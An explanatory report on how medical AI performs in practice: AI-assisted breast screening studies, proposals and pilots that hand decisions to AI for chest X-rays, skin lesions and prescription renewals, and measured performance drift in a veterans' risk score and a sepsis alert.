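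Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and had to change their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each set of radiologists was to use the AI viewer for scans with a normal tag and for scans without one, then used a method called overlap weighting. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 tagged scans. The method gives each of those 90 scans a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so each group counts as nine scans. Radiologists who used the AI viewer for almost all or almost none of their scans therefore have little effect on the result.

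The study's published counts make it possible to separate the two parts of the adjustment. The middle row below is a simple recalculation that gives both groups the same share of scans with a normal rating:

| | Cancers per 1,000, AI | Cancers per 1,000, no AI | Recalls per 1,000, AI | Recalls per 1,000, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Adjusted for the AI's rating | 6.9 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
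| Adjusted for rating and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group has the higher detection rate in every row. The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment for readers. Without it, radiologists recalled many more women in the AI group. Radiologists who recall a lot of women were presumably more likely to use the AI, and if so the adjustment is right. But the evidence for this finding is still weaker than the evidence that AI increased detection.

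Some bias in the detection result may remain too. Among scans that the AI did not rate normal, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough to trigger the safety net, so the AI group may have had slightly more obvious cancers. Eisemann and colleagues also ran their model with the AI replaced by a placebo, which should have no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but the interval, from −9.9% to 11.6%, is wide enough to include a bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

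### Before and after AI in Denmark and the United States

Other services have compared their results before and after they introduced AI. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while recalls fell by about 20.5%. (The review describes this as the national programme, but de Vries and colleagues place it in the capital region.)

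In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each scan. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) examines a nationwide deployment there. The AI assisted the radiologist, and a breast imaging specialist also reviewed cases the AI flagged as at risk. The vendor's summary, DeepHealth's *National deployment of AI-driven workflow has equitable impact in breast cancer screening*, reports that cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

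In a before-and-after comparison, every other change between the two periods is counted as an effect of the AI. These changes can be large. At the Scottish site that de Vries and colleagues studied, routine double reading without AI found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during their study and 8.0 in an earlier one, a bigger difference than any of the gains reported for AI. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have delayed women's screening, that cancer rates may have varied, or that readers may have tried harder because they knew about the study.

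The German and American studies both found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the Danish one slightly more. The randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI. These studies have different weaknesses, so bias is unlikely to explain all of the gains. The effect on recalls is much less consistent. Recall rates fell in Denmark, rose in the United States and hardly changed in Germany after adjustment, so a service can't assume that its rate will stay the same.

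### Google's system on past English scans

Kelly and colleagues tested Google's AI on scans of 115,973 women from five English services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. With 39 months of follow-up, they could count 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next screen, as well as the 876 that readers had found at the time. The AI alone flagged 54.1% of these cancers, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, and the reader cleared 95.2%.

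The AI did best on women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and found at least as many cancers. A likely reason is that these women have no earlier scans, which human readers normally use for comparison but this AI never does.

Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The human-AI pair flagged most of the cancers that the two humans had flagged, missing 40. It also flagged 231 that the two humans had not, for a net gain of 191 cancers. Of those 231 cancers, 215 were invasive or high-grade.

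These figures compare two pairs, but complementarity requires a pair to outperform its own better member. The human-AI pair did so on detection, flagging about 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the AI alone and 7.5 for the first reader alone. But a pair that flags a scan whenever either member does will almost always detect more cancers than either member alone, so a fair test has to include arbitration.

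The comparison with two humans also favours the AI because the AI judged every scan independently, while at four of the five services the second human reader could see the first reader's verdict. Seeing it probably made the two readers' errors more correlated and left fewer extra cancers for the second reader to find.

Arbitration would probably eliminate most of the 191-cancer gain. When Warren and colleagues used live arbiters for two of the same five services, the human-AI pair's lead over two human readers shrank from about 70 cancers to about 9. Their published percentages imply that the human-AI pair flagged about 473 of 723 cancers before arbitration and two humans about 403, compared with about 356 and 347 after arbitration.

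Two things may explain why the arbiters dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. The AI had placed an average of 1.27 marks in the wrong spot in each of these cases, compared with 0.52 for cancers overall. Earlier scans were also available for 75% of them, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. If a suspicious area has not changed in three years, an arbiter has a good reason to dismiss the mark, and she knows that the AI has not compared the scans. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable when earlier scans existed.

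The effect on workload is clearer:

| | Two humans | Human and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, with an arbitration counted as five readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

Readings fall by slightly less than half because the AI could not process the scans of about 9,000 women, such as those with implants, so two humans still had to read them. The saving in total time is fairly safe, since it would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 readings.

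The increase in arbitration depends on local rules. Warren and colleagues measured a 142% rise at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and a 22% rise at the centre that already arbitrated every flagged case. In services that let radiographers read scans but not arbitrate, the AI could save radiographers time but give radiologists more work. Xi and Golden (2026) of Google, in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, put the British shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%. They acknowledge that the system has not yet been proven effective in live clinical practice.

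### The silent run at 12 London sites

Kelly and colleagues next ran the AI silently at two London services with 12 screening sites, for about two months each. It read the scans of 9,266 women, each typically within 18 minutes, whereas the first human reading took about two days.

The thresholds, set on scans from around 2016, soon proved too low. The researchers had planned to check the results after two weeks, with two limits in mind. The AI should flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and it should not raise the predicted arbitration rate to 2.5 times the rate with two humans. The reset brought the AI's rates closer to the first reader's:

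| Share of women flagged | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The reset brought service 1 just within the first limit. At service 2, the AI's flag rate was still 5.3 points higher than the first reader's. If the AI had been in live use, most of the extra flags would have gone to arbitration. A service that reset the threshold only once would therefore have been left with a large avoidable workload.

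The human readers' rates also changed between the two periods, although only the AI's threshold had been adjusted. At service 1, the human readers' rate rose by about a quarter, perhaps partly because more of the women screened in the second period had cancer. The change in the AI's rates therefore reflects both the new threshold and a different group of women.

Week-to-week variation makes smaller changes hard to detect. Suppose a service screens 600 women a week and its AI normally flags 10% of them. Chance alone will move the weekly figure between about 7.6% and 12.4%. The error in London was large enough to stand out, but a rise from 10% to 11% would not.

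A loss of sensitivity is even harder to detect. Screening found 73 cancers during the London run, or roughly eight a week across both services. With an average of eight, the weekly count would almost always fall between 3 and 14 by chance alone. If the AI began to miss a quarter of the cancers it used to find, the average would fall to six, and no single week would look unusual. Kelly and colleagues say their study was too short to assess whether the AI's performance was stable.

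### What observation adds to trials

While MASAI used one type of mammography machine, PRAIM used machines from five manufacturers. It also included 119 radiologists, whom the researchers did not select by experience. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, as vendors do in ordinary use. These conditions make the average result more relevant to other screening services, but the average can't show whether one of the updates made the AI worse.

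An AI reader's accuracy may depend on which company made the X-ray machine. In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI lowered sensitivity by 5.7 percentage points on scans from Siemens machines. Only 35 women with cancer had such scans, so the drop could be due to chance. Another plausible cause is that the AI was trained on too few Siemens scans. They made up 0.9% of its training images, while Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the English programme.

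Even a large screening study can have too little data on some groups. Kelly and colleagues found no clear pattern of worse performance for any ethnic group, but their data included only 21 women of mixed ethnicity with cancer. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. At about eight cancers per 1,000 women, this requires screening roughly 19,000 to 25,000 women from each group.

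Observation can also uncover problems nobody thought to test for, such as the German radiologists' habit of switching viewers. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues found that an old coding error had kept the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. The error occurred when the mammographer's computer session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two humans were still reading every scan, so these women received normal care. In a service that had replaced its second reader with the AI, they might have had only one reader until somebody noticed the error.

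In PRAIM, as in MASAI, detection rates don't measure whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Screening found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. It found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

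Follow-up should help show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous, because effective early detection should reduce the number of interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, including those whose radiologists rejected a safety-net alert, which happened 1,156 times. If many of these women later develop cancer where the AI had placed its mark, radiologists should probably accept more alerts. Comparing interval cancers between the AI and control groups will still depend on the statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose which scans to read with AI and longer follow-up can't change how they chose.

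## Decisions handed to AI without expert review

In the German screening study, radiologists still had to read every scan that the AI had tagged as normal. Delegation drops that step, which can save more expert time than any other arrangement but leaves nobody to notice when the AI gets a case wrong.

### The case for leaving the expert out

Supporters of delegating decisions to AI usually start by citing long waits for specialists. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, GPs referred more than 650,000 people for urgent skin cancer checks in 2023–24, and 120,000 people did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the 28-day standard. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and expect the shortage of radiologists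 to reach 40% by 2028. Only about 6% of the urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so specialists spend most of their time on people who don't need them, which delays care for those who do.

Supporters can also argue that expert review sometimes makes a good decision worse, as when the London arbiters dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged. If an AI is more accurate than the expert, and the expert can't tell when it is wrong, most of her corrections will be mistakes. It may then be better for the AI to decide some cases alone and for the expert to decide the others without seeing the AI's opinion, so that she can't defer to it.

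Radiologists could read far fewer scans if AI handled the low-risk ones alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 scans. Sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. At those rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women with two readers each and finds 8 cancers per 1,000 would save about 140,000 readings and miss about 22 cancers. A supporter would add that radiologists could use the time saved to find more than 22 cancers.

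Doctronic, an American company whose AI renews prescriptions, makes a similar case. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because patients don't take their medicines, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, co-founder Adam Oskowitz calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor." The evidence the company gave Utah doesn't support that claim. The company compared the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care cases and found that they matched in 99.2%. Agreement with clinicians can't show that the AI is safer than they are, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

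The argument also depends on the AI making better decisions than the expert would in the cases it receives. In the Wisconsin court trial, automatically following the risk score would have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

### The case for keeping one

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objects that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor should check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without such a check may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, many patients don't get the standard of care the board is defending, and it is fairer to compare the AI with a hurried doctor who signs a form.

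Other objections hold even if the AI is better than the hurried doctor. An average error rate gives a small mistake the same weight as a fatal one. It also describes only the cases used to test the AI, while real patients include people the tests left out.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for commercial radiology AI usually make the professional who uses it responsible for the decision, which makes little sense when no professional is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable, and others the hospital.

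Finally, when an expert and an AI both judge a case, the hospital can compare their decisions without extra work, and each disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong. Delegating the decision to the AI removes this comparison, so the hospital can't tell the AI's mistakes from its correct decisions until a patient becomes ill.

### Normal chest X-rays in Britain

Nash and colleagues propose that an AI should report the chest X-rays it considers normal, without a radiologist reading them, and pass all others to a radiologist. The doctor who ordered the X-ray could ask for a radiologist's opinion, and patients could opt out. British rules currently require a human to sign each report, so this is still only a proposal. However, one product, made by Oxipit, has European certification to report chest X-rays on its own when they show no abnormalities.

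Studies of such systems have reported sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are normal. With a sensitivity of 99%, the AI would wrongly clear 4 of the 400 abnormal X-rays. It would correctly clear only 168 to 402 of the 600 normal ones, so radiologists would have to read about 590 to 830 X-rays.

The four mistakes might be old scars or tumours, and a sensitivity figure doesn't distinguish them. Researchers also disagree about whether "normal" includes harmless changes that come with age or chronic disease, and a looser definition lets the AI clear more X-rays. Even a truly normal X-ray can be a poor reason to send someone home. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and an AI that is given only the image can't take the patient's history or symptoms into account.

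Radiology departments usually find reporting mistakes through discrepancy audits, which compare one radiologist's report with another reading of the same scan. Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays the AI has cleared, there is no second reading to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm instead, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

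That random selection has to be built in from the start. A hospital that adds it only after discovering a missed cancer won't know how long the problem has lasted.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is much closer to full delegation. A trained staff member photographs the skin lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM classifies it. If DERM finds signs of more than one type, it classifies the lesion as the most serious of them. When it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway and receives the result with advice on what to watch for. When it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

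NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows NHS services to use DERM this way for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, had first recommended more research instead. DERM is only for adults, and it can't assess lesions under nails, on the palms or soles, on mucous membranes or beneath hair. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. NICE also requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin.

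The results are fairly good:

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First study: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| First study: dermatologists viewing images | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Second study: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Second study: dermatologists seeing patients | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The confidence intervals for DERM's sensitivity and the dermatologists' sensitivity overlap in both studies. NICE concludes that there is no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither study tested whether the two are equivalent. In the first study, the interval for DERM runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, so it could be missing anywhere from about 2% to 15% of cancers.

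*NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) reports a comparison that makes DERM look better. Among patients whom DERM cleared, 99.8% did not have cancer, compared with 98.9% of those whom dermatologists cleared in person. But this measure, the negative predictive value, depends on how common cancer is and how many healthy people DERM or the dermatologists clear. With the figures from the second study in the table, and cancer in 6% of patients, it would be about 99.4% for DERM and 99.5% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists' value would be higher even though they miss more cancers, because they clear many more healthy people.

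When DERM discharges patients without expert review, the most important errors to check for are missed cancers. The company charges the NHS less for sharing later biopsy results, but surgeons seldom biopsy a lesion that DERM has called benign, so the results reveal many of its false alarms but few of its missed cancers. A service could find more missed cancers by matching discharged patients against cancers that doctors diagnose in the following years.

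### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its laws. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The AI checks the details against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

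In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although early news coverage described the pilot as working without doctors. Approval was still required in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The pilot's record is therefore of an AI working under review, and it is useful mainly for judging whether to remove that review.

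The results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare describes, work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| Neither of two doctors accepted the renewal | about 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

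Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations, though the state has begun an independent review. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case and usually agreed with the AI. With these second opinions included, at least one doctor accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations, which is the pilot's most favourable figure. But the second doctor didn't check cases the first had approved, so the second review could correct mistaken objections but not mistaken approvals.

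Both doctors also worked from the information the AI had collected, so if it never asked about a new symptom, neither doctor would know about it. The physicians in the Nigerian study examined each patient themselves. Examining even a small share of Doctronic's patients this way would be more informative than further reviews of the AI's notes.

On the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the state reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the office considers unlikely to harm ordinary users.

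A newer pilot in Utah goes further in one way, because the AI writes first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes one of eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes its review plan, which resembles Doctronic's:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
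|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewing any of 192 listed drugs | Prescribing any of eight acne treatments |
| Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks, each month | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Under these plans, the riskier drugs could eventually get the lighter checks. The likely harm from an acne cream is redness or peeling, while Doctronic's original list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. It also included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, but HealthDay does not name them.

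### Fewer errors, more harm

An AI can make fewer mistakes than a doctor and still do more harm. Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 prescription renewals. A doctor would make 300 errors, 2 of them severe, and an AI would make 100, 8 of them severe. If a minor error, such as an unnecessary delay, counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe one, such as a major bleed, counts as 100, the doctor's errors add up to 498 units and the AI's to 892.

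| | Doctor decides all | AI decides all | AI decides 9,500, doctor decides 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 298 | 92 | 102 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total harm | 498 | 892 | 302 |

The AI errs a third as often as the doctor but causes almost 80% more harm. This result depends on the weight given to severe errors. The AI would be the better choice if a severe error were less than about 34 times as bad as a minor one.

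The last column assumes that 7 of the AI's 8 severe errors involve a few high-risk drugs, which account for 500 of the renewals. On those 500, the doctor would make 15 minor errors and 1 severe one. Having her decide those renewals and the AI decide the rest causes less harm than having either decide them all, and she handles only one case in twenty. This is a simple form of deferral. Leaving anticoagulants off Utah's list would apply the same idea.

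A short trial would probably miss the severe errors. If there were 8 in 10,000 renewals and each patient made one request, a review of the first 250 patients would have only about an 18% chance of including one. The clinic would see that the AI was right 99% of the time and conclude that it could stop checking.

### When full delegation is unsafe

Severe errors rule out full delegation when nobody would catch them before the harm became permanent. Severity alone isn't enough, since doctors make fatal mistakes too. Nolla's acne treatments easily pass this test, because a patient whose skin peels will notice and can stop. Apixaban fails it, because a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may feel well until she bleeds. Refusing to renew her prescription isn't a safe default either, because she could have a stroke without the drug. She needs someone who can check her kidney function. The office's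 *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic's AI should have to consult patients' health records, which would help if the records contained a recent blood test.

All of these systems lack a timely reference standard. Biopsy results are rarely available for lesions that DERM has cleared, and the operators of an AI that reports normal X-rays would not learn of most of its misses. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but if a patient whose prescription it renewed is treated for bleeding, the hospital has no particular reason to tell the company. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. Delegation is more defensible if somebody actively checks outcomes, for instance by telephoning patients, as the researchers did in the Kenyan trial.

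DERM's record also shows how to treat cases outside the tested range. Its main studies included almost nobody with black skin. The company's newer data show no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Of the 27,747 lesions in DERM's most useful NHS dataset, perhaps 1,700 were cancers. Since fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancers occur in Black and Asian people, about eight of those cancers would have been in these groups. An AI that missed 30% of such cancers would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of catching all eight.

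Sending these patients to a clinician is a sensible precaution, and it adds little work because they make up only 2–4% of patients, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. It works because staff can see a patient's skin colour beforehand, just as they can see that a lesion is under a nail. They can't exclude a case whose unusual feature nobody has recognised. DERM has no separate label for several rare skin cancers, so it has to assign them to another category, which may be a benign one.

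A fallback is any route by which a case can still reach a competent person. DERM's fallback works well for lesions it flags, provided that dermatologists have time to review them. The national review that NICE cites reported 159 vacancies for consultant dermatologists in English hospitals. For a cancer that DERM clears, the only fallback is for the patient to notice a change and go back to her GP, after being told that the lesion is harmless. Escalation by the AI has a similar weakness. Doctronic's system passes on cases that it classifies as difficult, so it does not pass on a case that it gets wrong with high confidence.

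Human review can also be a poor fallback. Skin Analytics argues that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin, and that Black and Asian patients already face longer waits because of it. The company has an interest in making this argument, but it may be right. If so, NICE's precaution sends these patients to clinicians who also have too little experience with darker skin.

The last danger is that an AI repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. A dermatologist who tends to overlook one kind of cancer misses it only in her own patients, but the same weakness in DERM would affect every service that uses it. If the NHS used DERM throughout the urgent pathway and it discharged 30% of 650,000 patients a year, the published accuracy figures imply that roughly 400 to 900 of those discharged would have cancer. Dermatologists might well miss as many, but their misses would be more varied, and some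 would catch the kinds of cancer that others overlook.

A change to the system can spread just as widely. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found it too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. That would help some patients, but the AI that later works alone would be less cautious than the one doctors reviewed. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns, in a commentary summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that vendors may change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it got at the start. A company that makes its AI less cautious should have to restart the period of full review.

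On these tests, acne treatments are the strongest candidate for delegation and anticoagulants are the weakest. DERM is harder to judge because its errors can be fatal and its missed cancers are difficult to count. But its sensitivity seems close to that of dermatologists, and leaving thousands of people waiting also delays diagnoses. Using it for eligible lesions on white skin looks reasonable as long as someone tracks what happens to the people it discharges.

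### What a human in the loop catches

Many people would have a human approve every decision. DERM gives the best available measure of how much this helps, because some services have a dermatologist check the lesions it clears. NICE reports an estimate that this check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means the dermatologist would catch only about three of every five cancers that DERM misses.

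The reviewer also overrules many correct decisions. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. Suppose 1,000 patients include 60 with cancer. DERM misses 3 of them and discharges about 400 to 690 people in all, depending on which estimate of its specificity is right. The reviewer then recalls about 160 to 345 of the people discharged and finds roughly two more cancers. She recalls 90 to 190 people for each extra cancer, although some of them may benefit from seeing a dermatologist for another reason. At the company's price of £17 per review, each extra cancer costs about £3,800 to £6,500 to find, before any further appointments. That may be worth paying to find a melanoma, but this process uses up much of the specialist time that DERM was supposed to save.

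These reviewers often disagreed with the AI, but the experts in Dratsch's and Chanda's experiments followed wrong AI advice too readily. Errors may also be far rarer in practice than in those experiments. In the invented clinic above, a doctor who approved every AI decision without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so her record would look excellent.

Utah's doctors questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything. The published results don't show what happened to the patients, so it is unknown whether the doctors questioned the right renewals.

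A human's name on a decision doesn't show that the human reviewed it. Every Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name, but after the first 100 patients no clinician will see the prescriptions before they go out. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised, if she had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the clinician, who made no decision, but it means that her name doesn't protect the patient. According to TechTarget, Mello thinks the contract also leaves the company's own accountability for injuries unclear.

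A doctor who reviews a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy can protect the patient. In the later phases of Utah's pilots, doctors will review a sample once a month, when a patient with a 30-day renewal may already have taken all the tablets. A review that late can reveal a fault that is likely to recur, so it helps monitor the AI, but it doesn't protect the patient whose case is reviewed.

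## Measured decline over time, in models and in people

Regular checks like those planned in Utah are worth paying for only if AI systems, or the people who work with them, get worse over time. Few studies have followed a deployed system long enough to find out. One of the largest examined a model that uses patient records.

### Five years of a risk score for veterans

Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration runs a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) on the records of more than five million primary care patients. CAN estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, so it adds up weighted facts such as age, recent clinic visits and blood test results, and turns the sum into a probability. The service then ranks the veterans and gives each a score from 0 to 99. Several of its offices treat a score of 90 or more as high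 risk.

For *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, researchers recalculated everyone's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, always with the original weights, and checked what had happened to the veterans by the following March. The rows below come from the study's published figures:

| Scores from December | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
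| Veterans who died or went into hospital | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Share of them that CAN had flagged | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Veterans classified correctly | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Between 2016 and 2018, no measure changed by more than chance would explain. By 2020, the share of flags that were correct had fallen by four percentage points, which amounts to about 18,300 extra false alarms among some 549,000 flags. Overall accuracy didn't change, so a service that tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

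Most of this decline occurred because fewer veterans were hospitalized or died. CAN always flags the top tenth of veterans, so when there are fewer such cases, more of its flags must be false alarms. If CAN had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4% of its flags would have been correct. The actual figure was 14.3%.

This also explains why the drift was just as large when the researchers retrained CAN without the suspect inputs. They had identified 19 inputs that had shifted, many of them connected with the move from office visits to telehealth, and the paper's summary still names such inputs as significant contributors to the drift.

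The pandemic's part in the decline is less certain than the study suggests. The researchers examined 2016 to 2018 as the period before the pandemic and 2019 to 2020 as the period that isolates its effect. About two thirds of the fall happened between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, a step neither period covers. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores run only to March 2020, and the pandemic disrupted American hospitals only in the last weeks of that window. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in how the service recorded admissions.

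The main results combine all veterans. More than 90% of them are men, so a much steeper decline among women would barely affect the results.

### How a model can rank well and still be wrong

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people correctly by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A model's discrimination can decline while its calibration holds steady, and vice versa.

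Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of hospital admission for 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for another 1,000. In the first year, 400 of the first group and 100 of the second are admitted. Then hospitals begin to treat more people at home, and admissions fall to 200 and 50. The high-risk group still accounts for 80% of admissions, so a nurse with time to visit half the patients should visit the same half as before. But the model still predicts a 40% risk for that group when their real risk is now 20%. A clinic that offers an unpleasant treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is above 30% would be giving it to 1,000 people whose real risk is below that threshold.

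CAN's AUC remained stable, but the model became miscalibrated among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, the group the service acts on. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both December 2016 and December 2020, while the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Their records indicated about the same overall risk as before, but people with such records had these outcomes less often, so this is closer to concept shift than to input shift. The veterans were not necessarily healthier, because many sick people avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

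The usual repair is recalibration, which adjusts the stated risks without changing their order. It would do little for CAN, because the service uses ranks and the same veterans would stay in the top tenth. For 18% of the flags to be right again, the service would have to flag fewer veterans, and it would then miss more of those who go into hospital or die.

The decline also weakened a measure the service uses to judge its own care, the share of high-risk veterans who get a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but the kind of patient it covered changed. Over the same period, the proportion of these visits that went to veterans who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The visits may still have been right for them, since someone can be gravely ill for longer than 90 days.

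### The 91% figure

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, left the models unchanged, and measured their errors on later data. Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. People who sell or recommend monitoring often summarize this result as "91% of AI models get worse over time."

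That is good evidence that a model left unchanged tends to lose accuracy, but it does not measure the share of deployed tools that will fail. Vela and colleagues counted models whose errors grew, whether or not they grew enough to hurt somebody. By that measure, CAN would also count as declining, although it caught the same share of cases at the end as at the start. The 128 results are also not fully independent, because one change in a dataset can reduce the accuracy of all four models trained on it. And nobody was maintaining these models, whereas a hospital can retrain its own or move a threshold, as Kelly and colleagues did during their silent run at two London screening services.

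### A sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use an alert from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, to spot it early. Wong and colleagues counted these alerts at 24 hospitals and found that when Covid-19 arrived, the daily total rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled.

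The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al.) explains that Covid had changed the usual causes of fever in hospital patients. The model had learned from patients before the pandemic, when a fever on the ward quite often came from a bacterial infection that could lead to sepsis. By April 2020, a feverish patient was much more likely to have a virus.

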